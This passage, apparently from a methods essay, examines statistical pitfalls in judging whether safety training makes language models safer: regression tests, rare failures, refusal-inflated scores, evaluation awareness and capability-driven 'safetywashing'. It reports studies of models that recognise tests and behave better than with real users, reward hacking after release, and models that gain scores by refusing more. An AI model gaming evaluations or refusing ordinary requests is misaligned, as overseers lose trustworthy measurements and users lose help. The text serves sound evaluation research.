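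The check is this insensitive partly because it compares two separate intervals. If both models score around 75% on 200 prompts, each interval extends 6 points either way, so the scores must differ by 12 points before the intervals stop overlapping. But the standard error of the difference is only 4.3 points, so a drop of 8.5 points would be significant in an ordinary test. The five largest falls were therefore probably all significant at the uncorrected 0.05 level, even though the intervals overlapped. Comparing the models prompt by prompt, as Kübler and colleagues do, would have been even more sensitive. If a safety-trained model and its baseline had different results on 20% of the prompts, pairing would lower the smallest significant drop from 8.5 points to about 6.

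Ten falls out of ten would give a sign-test p-value of 0.002 if the results were fully independent, but they aren't. All ten methods were tested on the same 200 prompts, so an unlucky choice of prompts could count against all of them. The ten methods also started from only five untrained models. Three began with Qwen3.5-2B, and if its baseline score was too high by chance, all three would appear to lose ability. Counting each untrained model once gives five falls out of five and a p-value of 0.063.

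The size of the falls is stronger evidence than the count. The five largest alone imply an average fall of at least 5 points over all ten methods. With a standard error of 4.3 points per method, that is at least 3.6 standard errors from zero if the errors are independent, and at least 1.6 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The check had also removed methods with the largest measured drops, so the remaining falls look smaller than they are. Some general harm to instruction-following is much more likely than a coincidence.

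None of these methods would have passed a non-inferiority test on IFEval with a margin of 5 points. Because the standard error was 4.3 points, a method would have had to gain about 2 points to pass, and none did. In the OpenAI study, instruction-following rose by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +5.9. The lower end of the 90% interval is −2.7, so that model would pass with a margin of 3 points but not 2.

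### Failures too rare to count

A margin in percentage points, such as a region of practical equivalence, is too coarse for a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000. If training tripled that rate to three in 10,000, an evaluation with 200 items would still show no failures 94% of the time. Detecting the increase with 80% power would take about 80,000 prompts for each model.

The lower the failure rate a team wants to rule out, the more prompts it has to test without seeing a failure. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 299 prompts would be just under 5%, so 299 answers without a failure are reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 by the same standard takes about 30,000 prompts with no failures.

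Kaur asks how much a clean result should change the mind of someone who is unsure whether a model has a certain failure rate or half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result only lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, even a clean result on all of them can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

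These limits apply to prompts that rarely provoke the failure. Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per attempt if their methods usually succeed against unsafe models and usually fail against safe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then shifts the odds by a factor of nine, as much as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. A team worried about a rare catastrophic failure should therefore put more effort into targeted attacks than into lengthening a benchmark. But an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a model is safe.

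### More frequent refusals

Even without regressions, the gains may come from something other than better judgement. Refusing is an easy way to do well on many safety evaluations. In the OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. If every extra refusal replaced a complete failure with a perfect score, the extra refusals alone would add 10.7 points to the average on those evaluations, more than the mean gain of 9.1 points across all 53 evaluations.

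The increase was concentrated in a few evaluations. The refusal rate rose from 7% to 40% on an evaluation of emotional reliance, and from 14.5% to 30.6% on one of deceptive tool use. Refusing may be the right response to some of those requests. In everyday chats the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is still low but nearly double.

Whether caution earns an undeserved gain depends on the scoring rule. In their July 2026 audit of agent-safety evaluations, Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

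F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the cases are unsafe, so a model that labels every case unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, better than five of the 21 models tested. A safety team can do a similar check before training by calculating what a model that refused everything would score on each evaluation.

Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed refusals by comparing only the items that neither model refused. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with a mean gain of 11.0 points and a median of 9.0, and 14 of the gains were significant. Seven of the 20 evaluations measure the traits used in training, and their gains average 19.9 points. The trained model also did better on 12 of the other 13, but the mean gain across those 13 was 6.1 points and the median 5.4. Two of the most safety-relevant scores barely changed. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning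 fell by 0.3 points, and the anti-scheming score rose by 0.2. Refusals had risen on both evaluations.

Refusals can still affect a comparison that leaves out refused items. Suppose two models would each answer a random half of the items harmfully, and training only makes one of them refuse half the times it would have done so. Out of 100 items, the trained model gives 50 good answers, 25 harmful ones and 25 refusals. On the items it answers, 67% of its answers are good, compared with 50% of the baseline's answers to the same items. The comparison shows a gain of 17 points even though the trained model never replaced a harmful answer with a helpful one. In the OpenAI comparison, refusals are unlikely to explain the whole gain, especially on impossible coding problems, where the trained model refused less often and still gained 21.8 points, but the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of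 the gain is due to refusals.

The helpfulness-reward control tests a different explanation, that practice on these conversations alone improved the model. The generic-helpfulness reward produced no significant gain on ten evaluations, and the beneficial-trait reward produced significant gains on seven of them. This supports the view that the reward matters. A direct test of the difference between the two trained models would be better evidence, because one result can be significant and another not even when the two differ little. The control also does not rule out refusals as an explanation, because the beneficial-trait reward may have taught the model to refuse.

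### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would with real users, its scores are misleading. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to features of tests from one that behaves well in tests to serve some other objective. The two can behave identically throughout an evaluation, so evaluators can't tell them apart by their scores.

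Like a grader's bias, evaluation awareness cancels out of a comparison if it affects both models equally. It biases the comparison if training makes the model better at recognising tests or more inclined to act on that recognition. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their experiments on larger models by rejecting methods that increased evaluation awareness.

The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which suppressing awareness-related activity inside a model increased its misbehaviour, which suggests that some apparent safety gains came from recognising the test. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved similarly whether or not they said they were in a test. Both findings could be true because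 a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures three things separately in six open models: whether a model represents the test internally, whether it says so, and whether that affects its answers.

More realistic wording can't always solve the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some dangerous behaviours can occur only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in practice. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

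Evaluators can elicit more ordinary behaviour by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next response. The new model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in actual use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. There were 13 comparable categories of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them. Using prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before gave the correct direction for only 7.

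The forecasts were sometimes far off, though. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of one form of reward hacking per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. Their planned search for new kinds of misbehaviour also had a detection threshold of about three cases in 100,000, so tests that use real conversations are more realistic but can still miss rare failures.

If the trained model in the OpenAI study had only learned to behave well in obvious tests, it should have gained little or nothing on the 16 evaluations that use real traffic. It did better on 14 of them, with a mean gain of 3.6 points. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of the improvement, but it could still explain part of the much larger gains on the other evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that awareness may have contributed.

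### Higher general ability

A more capable model may do better on a safety evaluation because it knows more facts or understands the question. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 ability tests into one capability score and compared it with safety scores across chat models. Scores on many safety tests rose with capability. The capability score had a rank correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, a test of how well answers match human preferences that researchers often used to measure alignment. That was higher than the average correlation between the ability tests, which was 0.68. They used the term *safetywashing* for presenting such improvements in ability as progress on safety.

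Wang and colleagues audited more recent models and found a less uniform relationship. A combined score on MMLU and GPQA correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary agent tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. In a larger group of 40 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only −0.16. The correlation with resisting jailbreaks was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41. The correlations also depended on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, MMLU scores correlated at +0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but at only +0.16 with recognising the safe ones.

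Greater ability plausibly explains part of the improvement in the OpenAI study. Besides the 4.7-point gain on GPQA Diamond, the trained model solved 30.5% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro, up from 23.4%. Better knowledge could easily help on evaluations of factual accuracy or health advice. Ability less convincingly explains a broad gain across deception, reward hacking and harmful agent tasks, since Wang and colleagues found that it helps with only some of these behaviours. A stronger control would be to train the baseline until it matched the new model's ability and then compare the safety of the two models.

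In Chen and colleagues' study, general ability is an unlikely explanation. Knowledge and mathematics scores mostly held steady, and instruction-following fell while safety improved.

### A bias that every evaluation shares

Refusals, evaluation awareness and a lenient grader can all raise many scores together. If *B* is the part of the gain that every evaluation shares but that doesn't reflect safer behaviour, then

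observed effect = true effect + *B* + chance error.

Averaging many evaluations makes the chance errors cancel but leaves *B* untouched. Suppose *B* were 2 points in the ten-evaluation table. Removing it would change every summary of the benefit:

| Summary | As observed | Without a shared bias of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations better, equal, worse | 8, 0, 2 | 4, 1, 5 |
| Mean | +3.0 | +1.0 |
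| Median | +1.75 | −0.25 |
| Fixed-effect mean | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Random-effects mean, simple version | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Heterogeneity τ, simple estimate | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The heterogeneity is the same in both columns, so a check for unusual variation between evaluations would not reveal the bias. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help, and adding more evaluations makes the wrong answer look more certain. If a method had no effect, *B* were 1 point and each evaluation had an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the mean would be 2.1 standard errors above zero with ten evaluations and 4.9 with 53.

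A Bayesian can include *B* in the model with a prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 2 points and nothing in the data separates *B* from the true effect, the uncertainty about the average benefit will stay at 2 points or more no matter how many evaluations the team adds.

Only data in which the bias is absent or has a different size can separate the bias from a real benefit. In the OpenAI study, the mean gain was about 8 points smaller on evaluations with real traffic than on the others. If the true benefit were the same in both groups and only the artificial tests were biased, *B* would account for the whole difference. But *B* could be much smaller, because the two groups test different behaviours and may leave different amounts of room to improve. The comparison would also miss any bias that affects both groups equally, such as an AI grader giving higher scores to the trained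 model's style.
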